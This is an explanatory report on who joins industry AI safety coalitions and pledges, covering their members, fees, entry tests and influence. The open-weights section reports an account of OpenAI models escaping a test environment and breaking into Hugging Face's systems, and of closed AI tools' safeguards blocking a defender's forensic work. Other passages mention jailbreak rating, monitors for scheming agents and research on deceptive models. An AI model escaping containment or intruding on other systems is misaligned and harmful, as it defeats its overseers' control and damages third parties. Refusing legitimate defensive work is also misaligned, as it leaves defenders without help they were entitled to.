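# Who Joins Industry AI Safety Coalitions: Model Developers, Cloud Providers and Chip Makers

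## The firms, the layers of the industry and the coalitions

An industry AI safety coalition is a standing body in which competing companies work together on the safety, security or openness of artificial intelligence. Membership is voluntary. Some members train large AI models, some rent out computing power and some make processors, and the mix varies considerably between coalitions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance a few months later to promote open AI development. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory body of their own. Firms also sign pledges, which have no membership body. What a firm sells partly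 explains which coalitions it joins.

### From chips to applications

The AI industry has roughly four layers. Chip makers sell accelerators, the processors used to train and run models. Nvidia dominates this market; AMD, Intel and Cerebras compete with it. Cloud providers buy accelerators in bulk, install them in data centres and rent out time on them. They also host other companies' models and sell access to them, so a customer can use a model without dealing with the firm that trained it. Model developers, or labs, train models on their own hardware or a cloud provider's. Application firms turn models into products or use them in their own business. Uber, for instance, has built a system that traces what AI agents (models that act through software tools) do on its machines. The system covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day across 30,000 devices, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders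 Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

Companies at each layer control something that the others mostly cannot. A chip maker allocates scarce processors. A cloud provider knows who is renting its machines and can close an account. Only the developer of a closed model can test it before release and hold it back. The application firm chooses which files, accounts and payments an agent can reach. The Open Secure AI Alliance takes a similarly wide view of what needs securing. According to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), its list ranges from the model and the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to hardware that isolates workloads and protects cryptographic keys. If that view is right, neither a coalition of labs alone nor one without them can deal with the whole problem.

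Few of the large firms stay in one layer. Google trains the Gemini models, rents out computing through Google Cloud and designs its own accelerators, the Tensor Processing Units. Amazon and Microsoft are mainly cloud providers, with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure, but both also train models and design chips. Nvidia earns its money from accelerators and also releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It lists separate model families for AI agents, robots, self-driving cars and biology. These models can help Nvidia sell chips, because whoever runs one needs processors. The security company CrowdStrike, for example, is adapting one of Nvidia's small models for cyber defence.

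A firm's label reflects its main AI business. For example, Nvidia is a chip maker, and Amazon and Microsoft are cloud providers. Google fits two labels about equally well, so the Frontier Model Forum has two or three cloud providers as members, depending on Google's label.

Which part of a firm attends also matters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists a director at AWS as Amazon's board member and the head of policy at Google DeepMind, Google's lab, as Google's. Another AWS director, David Nalley, became chair of the governing board of the Agentic AI Foundation, a body for open agent standards, in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Amazon trains its own models but takes part in both bodies through its cloud division.

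### What a body can make its members do

The Frontier Model Forum is a trade non-profit, registered as a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues. Its member firms fund it through fees, their representatives make up its board, and it does not lobby, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. It is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, or about half a million dollars per member.

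The Forum has most of its power over a firm when the firm applies to join. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires an applicant to show, among other things, that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's release, and to promise at least three years of financial support. The criteria name no penalty for a member that later falls short, and a board of members would have to impose one on a fellow member. In March 2025 the firms accepted something closer to a continuing obligation when they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement leaves each firm to decide how to build and release its models.

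An open-source foundation gives rival firms a neutral owner for code and standards that all of them use. The best known is the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after the Linux operating system and many other shared software projects. It hosts the Agentic AI Foundation, where companies buy membership in tiers, including Gold and Silver. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 members in total on 22 October 2026. A foundation of this type decides what goes into a standard but has no say over how members train or test their models. Once enough products use the standard, a firm that ignores it will have agents that no longer connect to everyone else's.

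The Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in September 2026, and applicants are now vetted, as Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported. The alliance's most ambitious project is a scheme to collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses and publish the lessons. In August the scheme was a non-binding draft open for comment.

The pressure on a firm that signs a pledge comes from outside, from the press, customers and the government that hosted the signing. Six firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, promising internal controls, external audits and oversight by a committee of the board. The Accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On 3 December the signatories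 and administration officials agreed on dates, including the end of December 2026 for hiring an external auditor, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The signatories also promised to keep meeting, so the Accord is starting to look a little like a coalition.

The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented on 4 December 2026, give outsiders much less to check. Developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), and the principles set no dates.

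A self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its members and checks that they follow them. None exists yet for frontier AI, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create one, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms. The plan covers standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but so far it includes no enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

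That gap matters because FINRA's strength comes from US law obliging most brokers to join, a government agency supervising it, and expelled firms losing their business with the public. The three labs want to proceed without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A lab that disliked a ruling could leave unless a law or a large customer made membership a condition of doing business. The details also rest on unnamed sources, though OpenAI confirmed in a statement of 15 September that the three are working on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported.

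### The main bodies in December 2026

Membership figures need a date because rosters change quickly and the coalitions do not always mark the changes. On 28 July 2026, Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* listed 37 founders of the Open Secure AI Alliance. Eight days after the launch, Nvidia put the total above 120 and announced that Amazon had just joined. Nvidia has kept adding names to its launch post, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which now counts Amazon among the "inaugural partners".

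By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum's own list of announcements, which runs to September 2026, shows no new member since Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* dates the Forum's founding to July 2023. The only count given here for the AI Alliance is from its launch in December 2023, when it announced more than 50 founding members and collaborators. Many of those were universities and public agencies, including NASA, so the total is not directly comparable with a count of firms.

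Names can mislead too. Elon Musk's AI business appears in these lists as xAI, SpaceX or SpaceXAI.

| Body | Kind | Launch | Convener | Members or signatories | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Trade non-profit | July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | 6 (September 2026) | Best practices, research and information sharing on frontier AI safety and security | Frontier Model Forum |
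| AI Alliance | Open network of firms, universities and agencies | December 2023 | IBM and Meta | More than 50 (December 2023) | Open innovation and open science in AI | AI Alliance |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Open-source foundation | December 2025 | Linux Foundation (host) | 305 (22 October 2026) | Open, compatible standards for AI agents | Agentic AI Foundation |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Coalition under an open-source foundation | 27 July 2026 | Nvidia; Linux Foundation since September | More than 120 (4 August 2026) | Open tools for AI safety and cyber defence | Nvidia |
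| White House Accord | Pledge | 29 September 2026 | White House | 6 (3 December 2026) | Voluntary safety standards for developing and deploying advanced models | Hindustan Times |
| Dumfries House Principles | Pledge | 4 December 2026 | King Charles III | Executives of six AI firms at the launch | AI that serves human dignity and benefits societies | The National |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Self-regulatory organisation | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | None yet | Common standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Stan |

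The coalitions argue for competing positions, but companies can join more than one. Microsoft co-founded both the Forum and the Open Secure AI Alliance, and Amazon belongs to both. Meta convened the AI Alliance and later joined the Forum, but it has not joined Nvidia's alliance. Nearly all of these companies will work together on a narrow enough task. Techzine reported that AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI are among the backers of Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that coordinates repairs to critical open-source software.

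### The dispute over open weights

Much of the rivalry is over whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. A closed model stays on servers under its developer's control, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut off access. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards. *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, published in July 2026 by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, raised the concern that Chinese releases would spread dangerous capabilities to non-state actors. Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves, and they point to an incident from the same month. By Nvidia's account, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Safeguards on closed AI tools blocked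 the forensic work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 actions with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines and contained the intrusion. This is good evidence that closed tools can fail a defender at a bad moment, though it is a single case and Nvidia sells the hardware that such a defender needs. Nvidia grants that people can misuse open models, but argues that the same is true of closed ones. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that how a company makes money helps to predict its view. This fits Nvidia well, and also Anthropic, which sells closed models and had not signed an industry letter in favour of open weights by 27 July. It fits Google and OpenAI less well, since they sell mostly closed models and signed the letter, but then stayed out of the alliance that grew from it.

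### Influence

From here on, influence means the power to set terms that others follow. A firm can have it through coalition membership, market position or access to governments, and a firm with one of these may lack the others.

Membership gives a company influence when the body's definitions have practical consequences. For membership purposes, the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Representatives of six companies oversee the Forum, and its definition helps determine which other companies can apply. The 305 members of the Agentic AI Foundation have no comparable say over who counts as a frontier developer, which is one reason member counts are an unreliable measure of influence.

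A supplier's market position can matter more than a seat on a coalition's board. Transformer reported that Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese lab DeepSeek, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, but that Huawei could give him only 16,000. Huawei's capacity in effect limited his plans, without any coalition being involved.

Access to governments is the hardest of the three to trace. Before the three labs settled on a body of their own, the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private AI regulator. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan, working from the same report, wrote only that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both versions may be true,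 and neither shows how much Zuckerberg's and Huang's opposition mattered. If it did matter, Huang, whose company has never belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, helped stop a regulator that three leading labs wanted.

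## The Frontier Model Forum and its entry test

The Frontier Model Forum's four founders wrote its entry conditions in July 2023 and did not have to apply for membership. In the more than three years since, the Forum has admitted two companies, Amazon and Meta, and it announced both on the same day. It has loosened its condition on frontier models, which most determines who can apply, but it still has only six members.

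### What an applicant has to show

The Frontier Model Forum's entry criteria cover capability, safety record and willingness to contribute. To show capability, a firm needs evidence that it has "the expertise and resources to develop or deploy at scale frontier AI models". This is a test of ability, so a company with enough researchers and computing power could in principle pass before releasing a frontier model. The criteria do not specify a benchmark score, training run size or number of users that would count as proof.

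To meet the safety criterion, an applicant must have publicly acknowledged that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and must have published guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, with the power to delay or suspend a release. Finally, it must support outside research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of how AI affects society. The acknowledgement requirement would exclude a company whose leaders dismiss these risks, even if its engineers were careful.

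In practice, the Forum probably requires more of a member's documents than the word "guidelines" suggests. The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that every member had published a frontier AI framework. In these documents, a developer names the severe risks it worries about, sets capability thresholds and commits to extra safeguards once a model crosses one. The Forum can easily check a framework because it is public, but it is much harder to check from outside whether the company follows it.

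A firm shows its willingness to contribute by promising to take part in workshops and to fund the Forum for at least three years. If the founders accepted the same minimum term in July 2023, theirs ended in July 2026. Amazon's and Meta's would end in May 2027. Once its term ends, a member could presumably stop paying without breaking its promise.

The criteria do not specify who decides on applications, and they mention no outside assessor or appeal. The board most likely makes the final decision, and its members work for the applicant's competitors.

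### "Develop or deploy at scale"

The founders' joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, opened membership to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models. It defined these as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, at most one company at a time could meet that definition, although the Forum had four founding members. The Forum later changed both the "develop and deploy" wording and the definition.

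| Date | What a firm must do | What counts as a frontier model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Develop and deploy frontier models | Exceeds the most advanced existing models | Google |
| May 2024 | Be building toward or deploying frontier models | Not defined in the announcement | Frontier Model Forum |
| June 2025 | Have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy them at scale | Outperforms all other models in wide use for at least 12 months | Frontier Model Forum |

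The 12-month definition was in place by September 2024. It lets a developer trail the leader by most of a year and still qualify, and the Frontier Model Forum widened it to bring in more firms that could contribute. A model can qualify on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities, such as skill at hacking. The standard rises over time, so a model that easily met it in 2024 would fail today, but the criteria do not mention retesting members.

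The change from "and" to "or" matters more for the mix of members, because a firm that hosts other companies' frontier models for many customers deploys them at scale even if it has never trained one. Amazon fits this reading well. When it joined, its cloud division, AWS, was selling access to Anthropic's models alongside Amazon's own, which were not clearly at the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum said only that both newcomers had shown they were "building toward or deploying" such models, so Amazon may have qualified on either ground. Microsoft, a founding member, was in much the same position, since its best-known AI products in 2023 ran on OpenAI's models.

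The criteria do not define "deploy", and read literally, the word covers more firms than the Forum can have intended. An airline or bank that offers a frontier model to millions of customers also deploys it at scale. Such a firm would probably fail on its safety record, because it has no frontier framework, but the capability criterion alone would not exclude it. Who meets that criterion therefore depends largely on how the members interpret it.

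Nvidia is harder to judge. A chip maker that only sold processors would fail, because selling processors on which other firms run models is not deployment in any ordinary sense. Nvidia does train models, but several of its model families are for particular jobs such as driving or biology, and the Forum counts only general-purpose models. One of Nvidia's general-purpose models would have to outperform every model more than a year old. However, the criterion refers to expertise and resources, and the largest maker of AI chips presumably has the resources.

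Nvidia would then need to document its safety work, and it has already promised some of this by signing the White House Accord. Signatories agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. They also agreed to form an internal team for this by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. If Nvidia does this, it will have the beginnings of what the Forum asks for, but it will still have no published guidelines unless it chooses to write them.

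Elon Musk's xAI trains its own general-purpose models, the Grok series, so lack of capability is unlikely to explain its absence from the Forum. The remaining explanations are its safety record or a lack of interest on either side, and outsiders cannot tell from the Forum's criteria which applies.

### From four members to six

When the founders announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, Futurism pointed out that Meta and the newly launched xAI were missing, although xAI had no model yet. Meta first joined the AI Alliance instead. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out of the Alliance, and ITPro suggested that their Forum membership might explain why. Meta joined the Forum as well in May 2024, so a company could belong to both. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the Forum would let the company continue its work on a "safer and open AI ecosystem". Meta was releasing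 open-weight models at the time, so open release evidently did not disqualify a company.

| Member | Joined | Board representative, 2024-25 | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 (founder) | Michael Sellitto | Head of global affairs |
| Google | July 2023 (founder) | Owen Larter | Head of frontier policy and public affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | July 2023 (founder) | Natasha Crampton | Chief responsible AI officer |
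| OpenAI | July 2023 (founder) | Sasha Baker | Head of national security policy |
| Amazon | May 2024 | Nicole Foster | Director of global AI and machine learning, AWS |
| Meta | May 2024 | Polina Zvyagina | Director of AI policy and governance |

The roster appears not to have changed since. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, named the same six firms in testimony to a US House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). The Forum's *Publications* list shows no new members after May 2024 and no departures up to September 2026.

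One later document raises a small doubt about whether Meta is still a member. In autumn 2026 the Forum published *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which presents a method for rating jailbreaks, or techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. It includes statements from executives at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Meta. This is weak evidence, since Meta may have had nothing to add or nobody free to approve a statement. The Forum has announced no departure, so six remains the best count of members for early December 2026.

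### Board, fees and the rule against lobbying

Most of the people on the board work in policy or public affairs. They can commit their companies to a position on risk, but the technical work depends on staff below them, and the Forum is too small to do much of it alone. The Frontier Model Forum reported revenue of $3 million in 2025, up from $2 million a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of spending on programmes rose from 55% to 61%, and the share on administration fell from 42% to 35%. Even if the Forum spent everything it took in, programmes cost it less than $2 million in 2025. Anthropic's head of public affairs thanked security experts "across member companies" for the jailbreak method, which suggests that those companies' staff did much of the work.

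The founders also promised to set up an advisory board within months that would represent "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The 2024-25 annual report lists the operating board but does not mention an advisory board.

US law allows a business league to lobby, so the Forum's rule against lobbying is its own choice. The rule probably helps keep the members together. Meta and Anthropic, for example, have taken opposite sides on open weights. Each can still lobby for itself, but neither has to worry that its fees will pay for the other's lobbying.

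The rule still allows the Forum to give government a good deal of advice. Between September 2024 and March 2026 it answered five US government consultations, on subjects from biological risk to AI agents. In his testimony Meserole said he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures, but he then urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones. One example he gave was the Forum's own agreement, to which all six members are party. This is ordinary expert advice and may well be right, but it favours the Forum, and a member of Congress might reasonably not see how it differs from lobbying.

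### Workstreams and the AI Safety Fund

The annual report lists four streams of work at the Forum: biology, cyber threats, the security of AI systems, and frontier frameworks. By June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Updates* showed a fifth, on nuclear risk. In the biology stream, experts from inside and outside the membership meet every two months to discuss threats, tests and safeguards. Their discussions informed three issue briefs, one of which proposed a level of biological capability at which a model should undergo further assessment or have stronger safeguards.

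The cyber stream produced the method for rating jailbreaks, which scores each one on how much capability an attacker gains, how wide that capability is, how easily the attacker can use the technique and how easily others could discover it. Before this, two companies could disagree about how urgent the same jailbreak was. The Forum is now checking whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and will take public comments until 21 December 2026.

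The AI Safety Fund pays for outside research. The Forum's founding members set it up in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors: Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The annual report gives the fund's size as $12 million, four times the Forum's 2025 revenue, while the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives it as "$10 million+". The Forum's list of donors, which does not include Amazon or Meta, doesn't show how much each gave, so the companies' share is unclear.

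The fund's first round of grants, which began in April 2024, gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by models. The second gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* of December 2025. The recipients include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and the University of Illinois, which is testing the cyber risks of agents that can operate a computer. The fund had asked for these proposals about a year earlier, which is a long wait because the models under study go out of date within months.

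Its best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, built by the non-profit SecureBio. The test has 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, on practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. A model that answers them well could help a malicious person get past the point where an experiment usually fails. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and planned to publish only after a review of whether the material was dangerous.

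The fund's limited independence is a weakness. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund until it announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum then took over. Some grants pay for tests of frontier models, so an organisation financed and overseen by six model developers now manages money for testing their products. This does not make the test questions less useful, but researchers who hope for another grant have some reason to be careful about what they publish on the donors' models.

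### The argument for a small club, and against it

Confidentiality is the best reason for keeping the Forum small. A company that finds a new way round its own safeguards can warn its rivals only if it trusts them not to leak the method, and each new member makes a leak more likely. The Forum is similarly cautious about what it publishes. It has proposed sorting biological test results into those to publish, those to share with trusted experts and those to keep private. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* requires expert review of all cyber material before release, because a paper on AI-enabled attacks can help an attacker.

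A narrow membership also lets the firms compare notes in detail, because all six build or host models that people try to jailbreak. A larger group would include many firms with much to learn but little to report, and the others might share less. Competitors who exchange information must also be careful about antitrust law, and Meserole asked policymakers for clearer guidance on what it permits. Adding competitors would probably make the firms' lawyers more cautious.

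These reasons support keeping the group small when members share secrets, but they apply much less to the rest of the Forum's work. By September 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, which anyone can read and to which an outside company could have contributed. Some of these texts are meant to influence what other firms do. The brief on biological thresholds, for instance, describes an "emerging industry consensus", but the Forum has only six members. Those members are not all independent of one another, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Outsiders can attend expert meetings or send in comments, but the Forum reviews the comments in consultation with its members.

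The Forum's published criteria offer only one class of membership. A second class with looser criteria could let companies help write public guidance without seeing confidential reports. This would address the complaint that the Forum includes too few voices, with little risk to confidentiality, but it would also let firms use the Forum's name without meeting its safety criterion.

The other objection is that members judge themselves. Futurism called the Forum "mostly symbolic" at its launch because no government could enforce its rules. That was a little unfair, since the founders had offered research and shared practices and had not claimed to police anyone. The objection is stronger against the entry test, because applicants submit some of their evidence in private and the Forum has never published an assessment of Amazon, Meta or its founders. Membership still serves as a public mark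 of good conduct, which outsiders have to take on trust.

Clegg had left Meta by September 2026, when Stan reported that he and Bill Gates were both speaking against letting AI companies regulate themselves. They were criticizing self-regulation in general. That same week, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards authority without the Forum's other three members. The three labs would have had less need for a new body if they thought the Forum could set and check rules, but they may also have wanted to keep the Forum as a place where companies can admit problems without fear of a penalty.

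### Who is missing

xAI is probably the absent company that matters most to the Forum's purpose. It trains general-purpose models and would face the same jailbreaks and attackers as the members, but it is outside the agreement through which they warn each other. It could still get warnings through private contacts or from the government. Nvidia's absence also matters, because its models and chips reach many developers that the Forum does not.

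The Hindustan Times list of firms that signed the White House Accord shows that which firms join depends heavily on who invites them. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all Forum members, signed. So did xAI and Nvidia, which are not members. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did the head of AMD. xAI and Nvidia are therefore willing to make safety promises alongside four of the Forum's members, at least when a president is the host and the text has no legal force.

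Neither the Forum nor the companies have publicly explained either absence. The Forum announces new members but does not publish who has applied or been turned down, so xAI may have been rejected or may never have applied. Musk's long feud with OpenAI, which he helped found, may be a reason xAI stayed out, though he did sign the Accord alongside OpenAI's president.

All six members are American, perhaps because of concerns about distillation and export controls. Meserole warned Congress about adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. He said foreign rivals could use it to catch up, and that the copy does not inherit the original's safeguards. The Forum published a brief on the practice in February 2026. A Chinese lab would be joining companies that regard firms like it as part of the threat. Meserole also asked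 for clarity on what export control law lets companies share, a question that would arise with a European member too.

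## Open-source alliances and foundations with open entry

Most founders of the AI Alliance would not have met the Forum's entry requirements, because universities and chip makers do not deploy frontier models, and few of the Alliance's software companies did when IBM and Meta launched it in December 2023. The launch announcement set no conditions on how members handled the risks of their own models. The later Agentic AI Foundation and Coalition for Secure AI are also much broader than the Forum but, unlike the Alliance, attracted most of the market leaders.

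### IBM, Meta and the challengers

Fewer than half of the 57 names on the AI Alliance's founding list are companies. The companies include the chip makers AMD, Intel and Cerebras, the cloud provider Oracle, the server maker Dell, and Hugging Face, Stability AI and Together AI, which worked on open models. Most of the rest are universities, research institutes and non-profits, including Yale, the University of Tokyo and CERN. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat are listed separately. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are not on the list.

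*IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023) describes the group as an apparent attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Darío Gil, then head of IBM's research lab, told Weiss that the past year's conversation about AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions", but did not name them when asked.

The founders' businesses explain much of this. A lab that sells closed models needs customers to pay for access, but most of the Alliance's large members earned their money in other ways, such as IBM from software and consulting, Dell from servers and Meta from advertising. Good free models would limit what their rivals could charge and might bring these firms more customers. The Alliance's chip makers also stood to gain from its aim of a "vibrant AI hardware accelerator ecosystem" built on shared software. Developers usually write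 AI software for Nvidia's chips first, so shared tools that also run on other chips help AMD, Intel and Cerebras and do little for Nvidia.

This logic doesn't apply to the universities, which don't compete with any of these firms. They gained models they could study, and IBM had also committed about $100 million over five years to university AI research.

The Alliance did not define openness strictly. A strict definition might have excluded Meta, one of the two conveners. Fortune (2023) reported that researchers had called Meta's claim that Llama 2 was open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". Meta's Nick Clegg said at the launch that the shared tools would help "whether models are shared openly or not", so a firm with closed models could have joined without changing its practice. The closed labs' absence therefore looks more like a choice about which side to support.

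### The Alliance in 2026

The conveners had not decided how to govern the Alliance when it launched, and they took about 18 months to give it a legal form. AI Alliance (2025) announced two linked non-profits in June 2025, when it had more than 180 member organisations. One, now called the AI Alliance Community, does research and education. The other is a trade association with the same 501(c)(6) tax status as the Frontier Model Forum. By June 2026, AI Alliance (2026) put the total above 200 organisations in 29 countries. The 2025 announcement called the Community "a registered 501(c)(3) organization", but in November 2026 a notice on AI Alliance's *Blogs* still described its application for that status as pending.

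The AI Alliance is also less open to new members than its language suggests. Joining the Community is free, but the Alliance expects each member to contribute staff time or other resources to at least one working group. According to the Alliance's *Join our community*, organisations can apply "by invitation only".

One published scale for the association's membership fees runs from $1,250 a year for a company with fewer than 100 staff to $75,000 for an anchor member, whose benefits include a seat on the programme steering committee. On its GitHub page, the AI Alliance promises AI that benefits more than "those who can pay to have a seat at the table". By July 2026 the association was advertising Platinum, Gold and Silver tiers, with a seat on a policy steering committee for Platinum members.

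Unlike the Forum, the association lobbies. In its appeal for members, the AI Alliance warned that regulation could block open models and that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded". Its plans for 2026 and 2027 include teaching Congress and federal agencies about open AI.

The Alliance's main technical work is Project Tapestry, a plan for institutions in several countries to train a shared model without handing over their data. Each site trains on its own data and sends only the updated weights to the others. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reported the first results on 1 September 2026, from trials across India, Australia and the United States. When the sites merged their weights half as often over the same total amount of training, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power, finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its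 Australian partner.

Tapestry also tried to adapt a model to a particular culture. Further training on local material changed the model's answers to surveys about values, but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. This suggests that surveys can make models look better adapted than they are. The Alliance published the result although it was unfavourable.

These are small experiments compared with what the leading labs do. Tapestry plans to have a small base model by the end of 2026 and, if the partners find enough money, data and computing power, to start a frontier-scale effort in summer 2027.

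The Alliance's other output is modest. In March 2026 it had about 50 code repositories on GitHub. Among the ten most recently updated, the most popular had 62 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Its project list includes some safety work, such as an introductory guide to trustworthy AI and DoomArena, a framework for testing AI agents against changing attacks. Members run some of these projects themselves, so the repository count understates their work, but the output is still small for more than 200 organisations.

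### Is Meta still there?

Meta is still named in the AI Alliance's materials, but its people are largely absent from the leadership. Under the plan announced in June 2025, an unnamed Meta representative was to co-chair both boards with IBM's Anthony Annunziata. A year later, the Alliance listed no one from Meta on either board. Yann LeCun, who was on the Community's board in August 2026, co-founded the start-up AMI Labs after leaving Meta. Tapestry's named partners do not include Meta, any large cloud provider or any chip maker.

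However, the association still listed Meta as a member organisation in July 2026. In November, the AI Alliance's home page carried Clegg's statement from the launch, although he had left Meta. The project list still includes Llama Stack, a toolkit that Meta started. Meta probably remains a member in name but takes little part in running the Alliance.

IBM is still active in the Alliance. In November 2026 the Alliance's blog featured a design for India's AI systems that IBM had published with BharatGen, an Indian developer and Tapestry partner. But IBM's formal role is less clear than it was. In August, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page listed Annunziata as chairman of the Community. By late November it no longer listed him on either board, and it named no one on the association's board. This may be a gap between appointments or an unfinished web page, but outsiders cannot tell who directs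 a body that lobbies Congress.

### What a seat costs at the Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. Its first projects were Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data; OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project; and goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. A large part of the business world can now join the Agentic AI Foundation, which is open to any organisation "building, deploying, or investing in agentic AI".

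A member's influence depends on its tier. The Agentic AI Foundation's published prices apply to organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Others pay $5,000 to $20,000 more.

| Tier | Dues | What they buy |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board, and direct input on strategy and new projects. Limited to eight members, with no places left |
| Gold | $200,000 | The right to nominate candidates for an elected board seat that the Gold members share |
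| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | A place in working groups, and eligibility to chair one |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | Participation in projects and events, but no vote and no board representation |

Silver dues depend on the headcount of the ultimate parent company, so a large firm cannot join cheaply through a small subsidiary.

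The eight Platinum members are the three founding contributors plus Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. Block (2025) promised a home for these projects where "no single company dominates", and eight equal seats make that plausible, but they do not prevent a group of companies with similar interests from dominating. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Giants On Board with New 'Agentic AI Foundation'* (2025) noted that AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Cloudflare had all joined at launch, so half of the guaranteed seats belong to firms that sell cloud services. No firm whose main AI business is chips has one. All the Platinum places are taken, so Nvidia could not buy one now and would have to compete for the Gold seat or wait for a Platinum member to leave.

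David Nalley of AWS chairs the board, and his job includes setting strategic priorities and keeping the governance neutral. He was previously president of the Apache Software Foundation, another large open-source body, for four years. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists a Google manager, April Kyle Nassi, as treasurer. Amazon contributed none of the first three projects, but it has a clear interest in them because AWS sells access to models from several developers, and a common protocol lets a customer connect any of them to the same tools. The labs also want a common protocol, though a lab might prefer one that worked best with its own models.

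The fees drew criticism within a day of the launch. On a public mailing list about web agents, Melvin Carvalho wrote that the foundation "looks like a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, pointed out that the web standards body W3C and the Eclipse Foundation, which develops open-source software, also charge fees, and said that such money mostly pays administrative staff. Cornejo was right that the practice is common, but Carvalho's point still applies to the board, because associate members have no vote. These members include Mozilla, several universities and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and they have to exert their influence through the foundation's projects. Outsiders can still make technical proposals, because the foundation keeps its community resources open to everyone.

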